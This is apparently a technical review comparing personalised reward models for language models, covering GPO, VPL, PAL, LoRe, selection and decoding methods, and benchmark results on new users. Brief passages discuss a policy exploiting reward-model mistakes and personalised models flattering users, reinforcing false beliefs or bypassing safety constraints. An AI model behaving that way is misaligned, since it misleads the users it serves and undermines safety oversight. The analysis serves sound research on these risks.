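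If GPO has learned from pairwise choices, it predicts which of two responses a user would prefer but doesn't score each response separately. Zhao and colleagues propose comparing every pair of candidates and picking the response with the highest average win rate. Suppose the candidates are a sentence, a paragraph and a page about descaling a kettle. GPO predicts that the user would choose the page over the paragraph 60% of the time, the page over the sentence 70% of the time, and the paragraph over the sentence 80% of the time. The average win rates are 65% for the page, 60% for the paragraph and 25% for the sentence, so the user sees the page.

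Now suppose the language model writes three nearly identical one-sentence answers instead of one. The page's win rate rises to 67.5%, but the paragraph's rises to 70%, so the user sees the paragraph. A BTL reward would rank the page and the paragraph the same way in both cases, because each response's score is independent of the other candidates. GPO's ranking can change because its pairwise predictions don't have to fit a single scale.

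The number of pairs grows from 6 with four responses to 120 with sixteen. But GPO's transformer is small and can process many pairs together, so writing and embedding the responses is likely to take most of the computation.

Sampling more responses brings diminishing returns. If the rewards of a model's responses follow a bell curve, the best of four is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of sixteen is 1.77 above it. These figures assume a perfect reward model. If the reward model's scores correlate at 0.7 with the user's true rewards, the gains fall to 0.72 and 1.24. Selection also works only if the language model writes something the user wants. If the user wants a brief answer and only 2% of the model's answers are brief, sixteen attempts have a 28% chance of including at least one.

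### Guiding the response as the model writes it

Reward-guided decoding applies the score while the language model is generating text. At each step, the system takes several likely next tokens, scores the text that each would produce, and raises the probability of the higher-scoring ones. Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the second leads to text with a reward one unit higher. If the system multiplies each probability by the exponential of the corresponding reward, then rescales them to sum to 100%, the second token's probability rises to 64%.

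This method can find responses that the language model would rarely produce on its own, but it needs many more scores. Checking ten tokens at each step of a 300-token answer takes 3,000 scores, while choosing the best of 16 responses takes 16. The reward model must also score unfinished text, although the training examples for GPO, VPL and PAL contain complete responses. This can be difficult because the opening words of a brief answer may look much like those of a long one.

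### Training one policy or many

The most direct way to personalise responses is to train a separate policy for every user, but this takes a lot of computation, as Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*. A language model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so separate copies for a million users would also need 14 petabytes of storage. A small LoRA adjustment or an embedding for each user takes far less space, although the developer still has to train it.

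Training the reward model takes little compute by comparison. Chen and colleagues report that a typical PAL experiment finished within two hours on consumer graphics cards.

PAL's structure suggests a cheaper alternative to separate policies, although the preprint does not test it. A developer could train one policy for each prototype and combine them for each user. Because a PAL-B user's reward is a weighted average of the prototypes' rewards, the earlier formula for the ideal RLHF policy gives

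π(user) ∝ π₁^w₁ × … × π_K^w_K

where π₁ to π_K are the prototype policies. Suppose one prototype policy gives detailed answers 88% of the time and the other 12% of the time. A user with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 should then get detailed answers 27% of the time. The formula applies to whole responses, so combining the policies token by token would only approximate it.

VPL instead uses one policy for everybody and gives it the vector z as an extra input. Poddar and colleagues train it as follows:

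1. Take a recorded sequence of actions and draw a random z from the prior.
2. Use the reward model to label each state in the sequence with the reward for a user with that z.
3. Repeat for the other recorded sequences.
4. Train the policy to choose actions that bring high total reward, given the current state and z.

For a new user, the encoder infers z from the context examples, and the policy uses it without further training. The policy network has to be large enough to learn behaviour for many kinds of user. Poddar and colleagues increase it from two layers of 256 units to four layers of 1,024 when there are more than five users.

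Drawing z from the prior works only if real users' vectors resemble samples from it. The KL term in VPL's objective encourages this, but the UltraFeedback-P experiments set its weight to zero. The policy could then be trained on vectors that match no real user. Drawing z from the encoder's outputs for training users would avoid this.

### Putting users' rewards on a common scale

A shared policy also has trouble if one user's rewards are much larger than another's. Poddar and colleagues found that different values of z produced rewards on very different scales. In their example, a user prefers state A to state B, and rewards of 100 and 50 fit this choice exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0.

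A shift in rewards like the one in the example can matter in tasks with many steps. VPL's control experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, so each step counts 1% less than the one before. Adding 50 to the reward at every step would raise the discounted total by up to 5,000 over a long run. A network that estimates long-run rewards for all users would have to represent that offset as well as the much smaller differences between good and bad moves.

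Multiplying rewards, by contrast, changes the choice rates that the BTL formula predicts. If two options' rewards differ by 1, the formula predicts that the user will choose the higher-reward option 73% of the time. If they differ by 10, it predicts more than 99.9%. A model should therefore be able to learn the right scale from a user's inconsistent choices. But the simulated users in VPL's maze always preferred the state closer to their goal. When choices are perfectly consistent, widening the gaps always reduces the BTL loss, so the final size of the rewards depends on details such as when training stops.

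Poddar and colleagues' remedy replaces each raw reward with the expected probability that the user would prefer that state to others:

score(s, z) = average over s′ of σ(r(s, z) − r(s′, z))

Here s′ runs over a comparison set, and σ is the logistic function from the BTL formula. Suppose a robot can leave a bowl in three places, and two users have opposite preferences. Each new score below is the average chance that the user prefers that place to each of the other two.

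| Place | User 1: raw reward | User 1: new score | User 2: raw reward | User 2: new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | 4 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Table | 2 | 0.50 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Sofa | 0 | 0.07 | 40 | 1.00 |

With raw rewards, the gap between the best and worst place is ten times as large for user 2, so a shared policy earns much more reward by pleasing that user. With the new scores, the gaps are 0.86 and 1.00. Adding 50 to all of user 2's raw rewards would not change the new scores, which always preserve each user's ranking.

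The new scores lose some information about the strength of preferences. Once an outcome beats almost everything in the comparison set, its score is close to 1, so the policy gains little reward for turning a good outcome into an excellent one. Every user's scores also lie between 0 and 1, which limits how much any user's preferences can count, however much is at stake for them.

In the experiments, the comparison set contained 1,000 states drawn at random from the recorded data. A language model would need a different set for each prompt, since it makes little sense to ask whether someone prefers an answer to one prompt over an answer to another.

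Poddar and colleagues compared this remedy with two simpler ones on the maze task. Dividing each user's rewards by their average distorted the rewards badly and led to very poor results. One likely reason is that the arbitrary constant in BTL rewards can make the average negative or close to zero. Dividing all rewards by the largest one worked reasonably well, but the new scores led to a higher success rate. On a task with a robot arm, these two methods did about equally well.

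### The simulated control tasks

Poddar and colleagues tested whether VPL could guide behaviour in four simulated tasks. In a maze, an agent had to reach the user's preferred location, out of two in one version and ten in another. On a tabletop, a robot arm had to place a box in one of two positions. In a house, a robot had to leave a bowl in one of five places or, in a separate task, tidy kitchen objects by material or by function.

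They compared VPL with a shared BTL reward, two versions of DPL, and an "oracle" policy that was given each user's true goal. They trained the maze and robot-arm policies by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded actions without trying new ones. The recordings contained 4 million steps for the maze and 5,000 sequences for the robot arm.

VPL had a higher success rate than the shared reward and DPL in all four settings. In the maze, policies trained on those baselines headed for the wrong place, while VPL nearly matched the oracle. With the robot arm, the baselines picked a position regardless of the user. Rescaling the rewards improved VPL's results. In the ten-location maze, VPL still reached individual users' goals, whereas the DPL policy pursued only one user's goal.

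Poddar and colleagues did not train a policy for the two household tasks. The robot had built-in routines for moving and handling objects, and it chose the place with the highest predicted reward, from five options in the bowl task. Most of the five simulated users liked the desk best, and the shared reward learned to favour it for everybody. VPL recovered all five users' preferences. It also beat the baselines with 100 users, whose rankings came from the 120 possible orderings of five places.

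The maze and robot-arm experiments show that one policy can use an inferred z to behave differently for different users over many steps, but they are a much easier test than writing. The recordings already contained ways of reaching the possible goals, so the policy mainly had to learn which behaviour suited which user. A language model has to compose responses that may differ from anything in the reward model's training data. Success was also easy to measure by checking the box's position. A language model could raise its predicted reward by exploiting a mistake in the reward model, so a higher score alone would not show whether the user liked the response.

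### Language models trained on personalised rewards

None of the papers that introduced GPO, VPL and PAL describes training a language model on its personalised reward. Zhao and colleagues suggest doing so with GPO when developers don't want to run a second model for every request, but they did not test this. Poddar and colleagues used VPL to train policies only for simulated control tasks, and Chen and colleagues tested only PAL's predictions.

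Li and colleagues trained language models with P-DPO, but without a separate reward model. The PReF study gives better evidence that a personalised reward can improve responses, because real people judged them.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on rewards they had adapted with about 50 examples, once for creativity and once for scientific rigour. On 200 prompts, a language-model judge preferred the creativity policy to one trained on the unadapted reward by 53.0% to 45.5%, and the scientific rigour policy by 52.0% to 44.5%. If two policies were equally good, a gap as large as either of these would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. The judge also compared responses on a stated quality, not on how well they suited a particular person.

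### Harmful, false and flattering answers

A policy that follows a user's tastes more closely will also follow the harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues warn that GPO can reproduce a group's harmful preferences, and that it may make the model less helpful or less harmless when the group's choices conflict with those goals. Poddar and colleagues warn that a personalised model could flatter users or serve people with malicious aims.

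False beliefs cause a similar problem. Suppose 30% of users wrongly believe that the limescale in a kettle is poisonous, and they prefer answers that agree with them. A shared reward model fitted to everyone's choices would rank the correct answer first, but a personalised one would learn to rank the wrong answer first for these users. Their comparisons show which answers they chose but not why, so the model can't distinguish a false belief from a preference for short answers. A shared model would also favour the wrong answer if most users held the false belief.

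*Personalisation within Bounds* (Kirk et al., 2023) addresses these risks with a risk taxonomy and a policy framework for language models that learn from personalised feedback. Poddar and colleagues suggest that the system's designer list topics on which the model must not personalise. In medical advice, this could exclude a user's preference for short answers as well as their false beliefs, so a more precise rule would personalise the style of an answer but not its factual claims. Style and factual claims can be hard to separate, though, because someone who prefers reassuring answers about a symptom may be choosing a kinder tone or a less accurate assessment.

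Poddar and colleagues also suggest using VPL's estimate of uncertainty to make the model stop or refuse when it can't tell what a user wants. But a user who consistently chooses dangerous answers gives the encoder clear evidence, so its uncertainty about them would be low. Their proposal to look for rare behaviour could flag harmless minority tastes, which a shared reward model already serves worst.

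Another design adds the same safety score for every user. Suppose a user's personalised reward is 5 for a dangerous answer and 1 for a safe one, and the safety score subtracts 3 from the dangerous answer. The totals are 2 and 1, so the dangerous answer still scores higher. Subtracting 6 would reverse the result, but not for a user whose raw rewards are ten times as large. VPL's rescaled scores solve this part of the problem because they always lie between 0 and 1, so a penalty greater than 1 puts every answer that the safety model labels dangerous below every answer it labels safe.

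The safety model can still make mistakes, and choosing answers by personalised reward can favour those mistakes. Suppose the safety model misses 1% of dangerous answers, and a language model writes sixteen dangerous answers for a user who wants that kind of answer. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 15%, and the personalised reward would then favour it over a safe alternative. Wang and colleagues warn that adapting a reward model to individuals could let it bypass safety constraints and reinforce addictive use.

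The main objection to a shared safety score is that someone has to choose it. If designers listed the forbidden topics, the choice would rest with the kind of small group whose influence Poddar and colleagues criticise. Learning the score from many people's judgements would bring back the problems of a shared reward model wherever annotators disagree about refusals.

Leaving the decision to each user would still be worse when the harm falls on other people, as it does when a user wants help with a fraud. A shared rule can also cover far fewer questions than a shared reward model, and a developer can publish it so that others can challenge it. A jury like the one proposed in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* could set the rule, although someone would still have to choose the jury. The case for a shared rule is weaker when the risk falls mainly on the user, for example when someone wants blunt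 advice about a dangerous sport.

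## Tests on common data against a shared reward model

The papers that introduced GPO, VPL and PAL used different data, so their results don't show which method works best. Researchers who propose newer methods often test the older ones and a shared reward model on the same data. In these tests, the three methods rarely beat the shared model by a clear margin on users who weren't in the training data.

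### The newer methods

LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, is a close relative of PAL. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, score a response with a weighted sum of B reward functions that all users share:

r(x, y, user) = w₁R₁(x, y) + … + w_B R_B(x, y)

Here x is the prompt and y is the response. As in PAL, each user's weights can't be negative and must add up to one, and for a new user, developers fit only these weights. PAL-B's formula is a special case of this one. PAL learns two-layer neural networks, whereas each LoRe reward function in the experiments is a weighted sum of the numbers in a response's embedding. With B set to 1, LoRe is essentially the shared model that Bose and colleagues compared it with, so the gap between the two mostly reflects personalisation.

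Like PReF and unlike PAL-A, LoRe can represent the user who wants both detail and humour. Its weights must add up to one, but training can make up for this by scaling up the reward functions.

*EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes each user with entries from a learned list, which has 256 entries in the main test. A language model turns the user's past comparisons into vectors, and the method replaces each vector with the nearest entry. The reward model takes these entries as input, along with the new prompt and response. EpiPersona gives people with similar tastes some of the same entries, whereas VPL can place a user anywhere in a continuous space.

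Their comparison also includes Meta Reward Modeling, which Cai and colleagues proposed in 2026. It trains the reward model's starting point so that a few training steps on a new user's examples are enough to adapt the model to that user.

### Accuracy on new users

Bose and colleagues simulated 1,000 training users and 1,000 new users with PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten existing reward models score eight responses to each prompt. Each simulated user has a set of weights on the ten reward models and prefers the response with the higher weighted score. They also used real choices from 40 annotators in the Reddit summary dataset and from 1,286 PRISM participants, treating half of each group as new users. Every method used fixed embeddings from Skywork-Reward, an existing shared reward model.

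Zhang, Yuan and colleagues used PRISM and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. They fine-tuned two small language models from 2024, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them only on new users.

The table gives percentage accuracy on new users, with the difference from the shared model, calculated before rounding, in brackets. The rows that name a Llama model come from Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, and the others from Bose and colleagues. The last column gives the range of published error margins. Bose and colleagues report standard deviations over 20 random splits, while Zhang, Yuan and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals.

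| Data | Labels per new user | Shared | GPO | VPL | PAL | LoRe | EpiPersona | Error margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse | 9 | 86.4 | – | 86.5 (+0.1) | 86.5 (+0.1) | 93.3 (+6.9) | – | ±1.0–1.3 |
| PersonalLLM, moderately diverse | 9 | 87.2 | – | 84.1 (−3.1) | 87.1 (−0.1) | 93.6 (+6.4) | – | ±1.1–1.5 |
| PersonalLLM, "near uniform" | 9 | 93.1 | – | 92.8 (−0.3) | 91.8 (−1.3) | 96.1 (+3.0) | – | ±0.8–1.0 |
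| Reddit, 100 labels per training user | 50 | 60.0 | – | 62.1 (+2.1) | 64.9 (+4.9) | 66.2 (+6.2) | – | ±1.2–1.5 |
| Reddit, 150 labels per training user | 50 | 64.3 | – | 62.7 (−1.6) | 63.8 (−0.5) | 66.7 (+2.4) | – | ±1.1–1.3 |
| PRISM, Skywork embeddings | 3.9 on average | 61.0 | – | 58.2 (−2.8) | 59.0 (−2.0) | 71.0 (+10.0) | – | ±1.0–1.2 |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-3B | Varies | 56.6 | 55.3 (−1.3) | 58.3 (+1.7) | – | 53.6 (−3.0) | 60.2 (+3.7) | ±1.3–1.8 |
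| PRISM, Llama-3.1-8B | Varies | 57.1 | 56.5 (−0.6) | 58.2 (+1.1) | – | 51.7 (−5.4) | 58.5 (+1.4) | ±1.2–1.8 |
| Arena, Llama-3.2-3B | Varies | 51.9 | 53.9 (+1.9) | 56.7 (+4.8) | – | 53.2 (+1.2) | 59.6 (+7.6) | ±4–6 |
| Arena, Llama-3.1-8B | Varies | 54.1 | 56.7 (+2.6) | 54.9 (+0.9) | – | 52.5 (−1.6) | 57.5 (+3.4) | ±4–6 |

Meta Reward Modeling scored 55.7% and 57.1% on PRISM with the two Llama models, no better than the shared model. It scored 56.8% and 56.7% on Arena, but that test set has only 284 pairs, so a five-point lead could easily be due to chance.

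PAL's 4.9-point lead over the shared model on the Reddit summaries is the only lead by GPO, VPL or PAL that clearly exceeds the error margins, and it depends on a weak baseline. The shared model learned from 2,000 comparisons, 100 from each of 20 training users. Adding 1,000 more raised its accuracy by 4.3 points and put it slightly ahead of both VPL and PAL. LoRe's lead also shrank, from 6.2 points to 2.4. The dataset's creators trained a shared model that scored 65.8% on a larger version of the data, close to LoRe's best result, although the test pairs differ.

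LoRe's lead on PersonalLLM comes from favourable data. Each simulated user is a blend of ten reward models, with non-negative weights that add up to one, which is exactly what LoRe assumes. PAL had the same advantage in its own simulations. The label "near uniform" also overstates how alike the last group of users are. The sum of a user's squared weights is 1 if they follow a single reward model and 0.1 if they weight all ten equally. Under the distribution Bose and colleagues used to draw the weights, this sum averages 0.55 in the last group, so most users still lean heavily on one or two reward models.

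VPL and PAL may have done badly partly because Bose and colleagues kept both methods' original settings, apart from choosing PAL's number of prototypes by validation. On PRISM, the training users supplied about 2,500 comparisons in total. By Bose and colleagues' count, VPL trains about 2.4 million parameters on top of the embeddings, while LoRe with ten reward functions would train about 47,000. With that many parameters, VPL can easily overfit 2,500 comparisons.

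Giving VPL and PAL more examples from new users hardly changed their accuracy, and Bose and colleagues found that the models' descriptions of those users hardly changed either. For VPL, this resembles the collapse that Kim and Kim reported. The standard deviations for VPL and PAL on PersonalLLM are identical in all nine places where both appear, so at least one set was probably copied by mistake.

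### When the test users were in the training data

Personalisation looks more effective in results for seen users than in results for new ones. On PRISM, PAL scored 70.8% for seen users, 6.8 points above the shared model, but two points below it for new users, who are the users a deployed product would serve. When the two groups are averaged, PAL scores 64.9% and the shared model 62.5%, so a reader who saw only the averages would not know that PAL did worse for new users.

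VPL shows a similar reversal with moderately diverse PersonalLLM users. It was 6.1 points ahead of the shared model on seen users and 3.1 points behind on new ones. This comparison is less controlled than the one on PRISM, because each seen user had supplied 45 labels and each new user only nine.

The shared model was also three points more accurate on seen PRISM users than on new ones, even though it can't tell users apart. Training on other judgements from the same people apparently helps even without personalisation, so researchers should subtract the shared model's accuracy separately for seen and new users.

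### What limits the margin

A simple calculation helps to explain why margins are so much larger for simulated users. Suppose users disagree on a share d of the pairs, and on each of these a share m of users take the minority side. Everyone chooses against their own taste with probability e. A personalised model correctly infers a user's side with probability q, so its accuracy on a disputed pair is

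q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

A shared model can do no better than follow the majority, which gives the same expression with 1 − m in place of q. If both models do equally well on the remaining pairs, the overall gain from personalisation is

gain = d × (q + m − 1) × (1 − 2e)

| Population | d | m | e | q | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two consistent users, disputed pairs only | 100% | 50% | 0% | 100% | +50 |
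| The same users, all pairs | 6% | 50% | 0% | 100% | +3 |
| A 70/30 split with some inconsistent choices | 39% | 30% | 12% | 100% | +8.9 |
| The same population, fairly good inference | 39% | 30% | 12% | 85% | +4.4 |
| The same population, poor inference | 39% | 30% | 12% | 65% | −1.5 |

The 6% and 39% are the shares of disputed pairs in UltraFeedback and MultiPref, and the other values are illustrative. In datasets that keep only disputed pairs, d is 100%, and for simulated users who never contradict themselves, e is zero. Real data have a lower d and a higher e, and both differences shrink the gain. Inconsistent choices shrink it further by making the context examples less reliable, which lowers q.

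The formula also shows that a personalised model can do worse than a shared one, since the gain is positive only if q is larger than 1 − m. When 70% of users are on the majority side, a model must infer a user's side correctly more than 70% of the time to beat one that always assumes the majority view. With only a few labels from each person, a personalised model can easily fall short of that, which would explain negative margins like VPL's and PAL's on PRISM.

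### Conflicting results for LoRe

LoRe was 10 points better than the shared model on PRISM in one study and three to five points worse in the other, although both tested it on new users. The first study used Skywork-Reward as its base model, which had already been trained to predict preferences from other data, so LoRe could build on its embeddings with very few parameters. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues started from language models without that training. They also used SynthesizeMe's test split, which contains conversations selected as suitable for personalisation. This may explain why even the shared model scored four points lower in their study.

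Each team also got the best result with its own method. Researchers usually know how to tune their own method and spend less effort tuning a competitor's, so a fair comparison would need an outside team to run both.

A gain of 10 points from fewer than four labels per user is possible, but only under favourable conditions. Suppose PRISM participants fell into two equally common types whose tastes differed on 39% of pairs, and each participant chose according to their type's taste 88% of the time. With four labels on randomly chosen pairs, the best possible inference would identify a user's type correctly 84% of the time, and the formula gives a gain of 10 points. If tastes vary in more than one way, four labels should reveal less about each person.

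### Adapting a set of reward experts

Wang and colleagues' sparse reward experts show how much a single method's margin over a shared reward model depends on the data. Their reward model contains 20 small reward functions, called experts, and a router that sets each expert's weight based on the prompt. Training encourages the router to use few experts at a time and the experts to differ from one another. To personalise the model, developers adjust only the router.

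One test used RPR, a dataset in which two criteria, such as clarity and creativity, favour opposite responses to the same prompt. After 50 examples of a criterion, the adapted model chose the correct response 72.1% of the time, averaged over seven criteria. A shared reward model scored 45.2%, worse than guessing, because several criteria conflict with the general preferences it had learned.

In another test, Wang and colleagues gave the same model 50 examples from each of five simulated PersonalLLM users. It reached 94.1%, only 1.7 points above the shared model's 92.4%. These users usually agree about which response is best, so the shared model already predicts most of their preferences correctly. Wang and colleagues emphasise the 2.5-point improvement from adaptation, but their model started slightly below the shared one.

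Their tests leave out GPO, VPL and PAL, and none of the users are real individuals. They include HyRe, a simpler method that reweights an ensemble of 20 reward models for each user. HyRe scored 93.7% on the PersonalLLM users. When the models learned from votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), HyRe scored slightly higher on RPR, at 80.0% against 79.2%. Specialised experts therefore don't always adapt better than an ordinary ensemble.

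### Giving a language model the user's past choices

Instead of using a personalised reward model, developers could give a large language model some of a user's history and ask which response that user would prefer. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues tested this with two open-weight models as judges, GPT-OSS-120B from 2025 and Llama-3.3-70B from 2024. The error margins are about 1.3 points on PRISM and 4 to 5 on Arena.

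| Information about the user | PRISM, GPT-OSS | PRISM, Llama | Arena, GPT-OSS | Arena, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 55.9 | 64.4 | 64.2 |
| One similar past choice | 54.4 | 55.8 | 59.7 | 59.3 |
| Five similar past choices | 56.5 | 56.2 | 62.4 | 64.1 |
| Summary written by Qwen3-235B | 57.1 | 58.4 | 61.0 | 61.1 |
| SynthesizeMe persona | 57.2 | 57.7 | 64.9 | 64.4 |
| Description written by EpiPersona | 59.4 | 59.2 | 66.1 | 65.0 |

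Adding five of a user's past choices to the prompt made almost no difference on PRISM and didn't help on Arena. Written descriptions of the user worked better on PRISM. *SynthesizeMe!* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) has a language model propose reasons for a user's choices, checks those reasons against the user's other choices, and condenses them into a written persona. The prompt includes this persona and the most informative past choices. A developer or user can read the persona, unlike VPL's vector.

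On Arena, a judge given no information about the user was right 64% of the time, while the best personalised reward model in the earlier table reached 59.6%. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues had only about 300 Arena pairs for training, too few for the small models to learn much, so starting with a better judge mattered more than having information about the user. With over 6,000 training pairs from PRISM, the small models caught up. VPL reached 58% there, about the same as the best result from a 70-billion-parameter judge given a summary of the user.

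Past choices helped most when the new conversation resembled the old ones. When it didn't, accuracy fell by 14 and 18 points for two methods that describe users in text, and by 4 points for EpiPersona. Both judges are weaker than the best current models, which may make better use of a user's history.

### Personalized RewardBench

A personalised reward model can score well on ordinary pairs of responses just by recognising the better answer. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this advantage by creating pairs in which the responses differ mainly in how well they suit one person. They took 2,830 questions, each from a different user, from the LaMP-QA dataset, which also lists what each user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model from 2025, wrote one response that covered these points and another that avoided them.

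Five annotators divided the responses between them and rated each from 1 to 5. For meeting personal needs, the preferred responses, which covered the user's points, averaged 4.8 to 4.9 depending on the topic, and the others averaged 1.4 to 1.5. Both groups rated highly for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but the preferred responses scored 0.3 to 0.7 points higher. Ma and colleagues describe the general quality as equivalent, although a shared model could use this gap to help identify the preferred response. The annotators rated responses against a written list, so the benchmark contains no choices by the users themselves.

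Ma and colleagues first tested existing models without giving them any information about the user. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 72% to 76% depending on the topic. When it was also given the list of what the user wanted, it scored 98% to 99%. This confirms that a model given the user's needs can tell which response in a pair suits them better, though Gemini had written the responses from the same list.

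Writing style partly predicts the correct answer. Simple classifiers that used only features such as sentence length or the frequency of common words like "the" scored 61% to 65%, though unlike the reward models, they were trained on examples from the benchmark. Rewording every response changed the scores of six reward models by at most 2.1 points, so those models didn't rely much on exact phrasing. Still, a score of 65% is less impressive than it would be if style didn't help predict the answer.

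Ma and colleagues tested altered versions of GPO, VPL and PAL. The benchmark has one question per user and no past choices, so the methods couldn't infer tastes in their usual way. They were given text about the user instead. For PAL, Ma and colleagues trained a network to predict a user's prototype weights from that text. They trained all the models on a personalised subset of Chatbot Arena. The table shows each model's percentage accuracy, averaged over the three topics.

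| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, no profile | Llama-3.2-3B, with profile | Llama-3.1-8B, no profile | Llama-3.1-8B, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared BTL | 70.4 | 68.5 | 59.2 | 61.1 |
| GPO | 64.0 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| VPL | 54.9 | 56.3 | 64.2 | 66.6 |
| PAL | 58.6 | 52.7 | 49.9 | 55.3 |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3 | 67.1 | 60.2 | 59.9 |

GPO and VPL beat the shared model by about four to six points with the 8B base model but lost to it with the smaller one, where the shared model's 70.4% was the best result in the table. The shared model scored 11 points lower with the larger base model, which suggests unstable training, so GPO's and VPL's leads with the 8B model are weak evidence for personalisation. The baseline may also not be a pure shared model. The paper says that the BTL version without a persona still received some context about the user during training, which conflicts with the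 "no profile" label.

Adding ten raw items from the user's past questions to the prompt also made existing reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to turn this history into a list of what the user probably wanted from the current answer. Giving reward models this list restored their accuracy and often raised it above the original level.

They also checked whether a high score on the benchmark predicts better responses. Six reward models each chose the best of 16 answers from a small language model, and a larger model judged the results against the user's list. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these judgements was 0.26, and it was 0.37 when the reward models guided training instead. Both were higher than for two earlier benchmarks, but with six models they could easily arise by chance. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy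 came second at choosing answers.

### General quality, safety and unusual users

Making a reward model easier to personalise can reduce its accuracy on ordinary comparisons. On LMArena votes, Wang and colleagues' sparse experts scored 60.2% before any adaptation, compared with 64.6% for a single reward model. A conventional set of experts scored 61.1%, so most of the loss came from dividing the model into experts. On two other datasets, the sparse experts scored within about half a percentage point of the single model.

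Wang and colleagues' policy training gives a little evidence on whether adapting to a user lowers overall quality, which these figures don't measure. A language-model judge preferred the creativity policy to the unadapted one on overall quality by 52.5% to 45.5%, and the scientific rigour policy by 52.5% to 45.0%. These results show no sign of a loss, but 200 prompts are too few to rule out a small one.

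None of these comparisons tests whether personalised reward models favour harmful answers more often than a shared reward model does. The pairs mostly come from general conversation, so overall accuracy would hardly change if a model became worse on a few dangerous requests.

The comparisons also don't report accuracy separately for people with unusual tastes, who in theory gain most from personalisation. Wang and colleagues' results on RPR come closest. For humour, the shared model agreed with the criterion 30% of the time and the adapted experts 81%. For creativity and originality, the figures were 19% and 60%. Adaptation didn't help with factual accuracy, which the shared model already favoured (86% for the shared model, 84% for the adapted one). This is the expected pattern if personalisation mainly helps people whose tastes differ from the norm, but adaptation used 50 consistent examples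 per criterion.

Testing this on real people would require enough labels from each person to tell unusual tastes from inconsistent choices. The PRISM participants in Bose and colleagues' test had an average of seven conversations each. Ryan and colleagues call for a large dataset of people who keep returning to a system and giving feedback as it changes.
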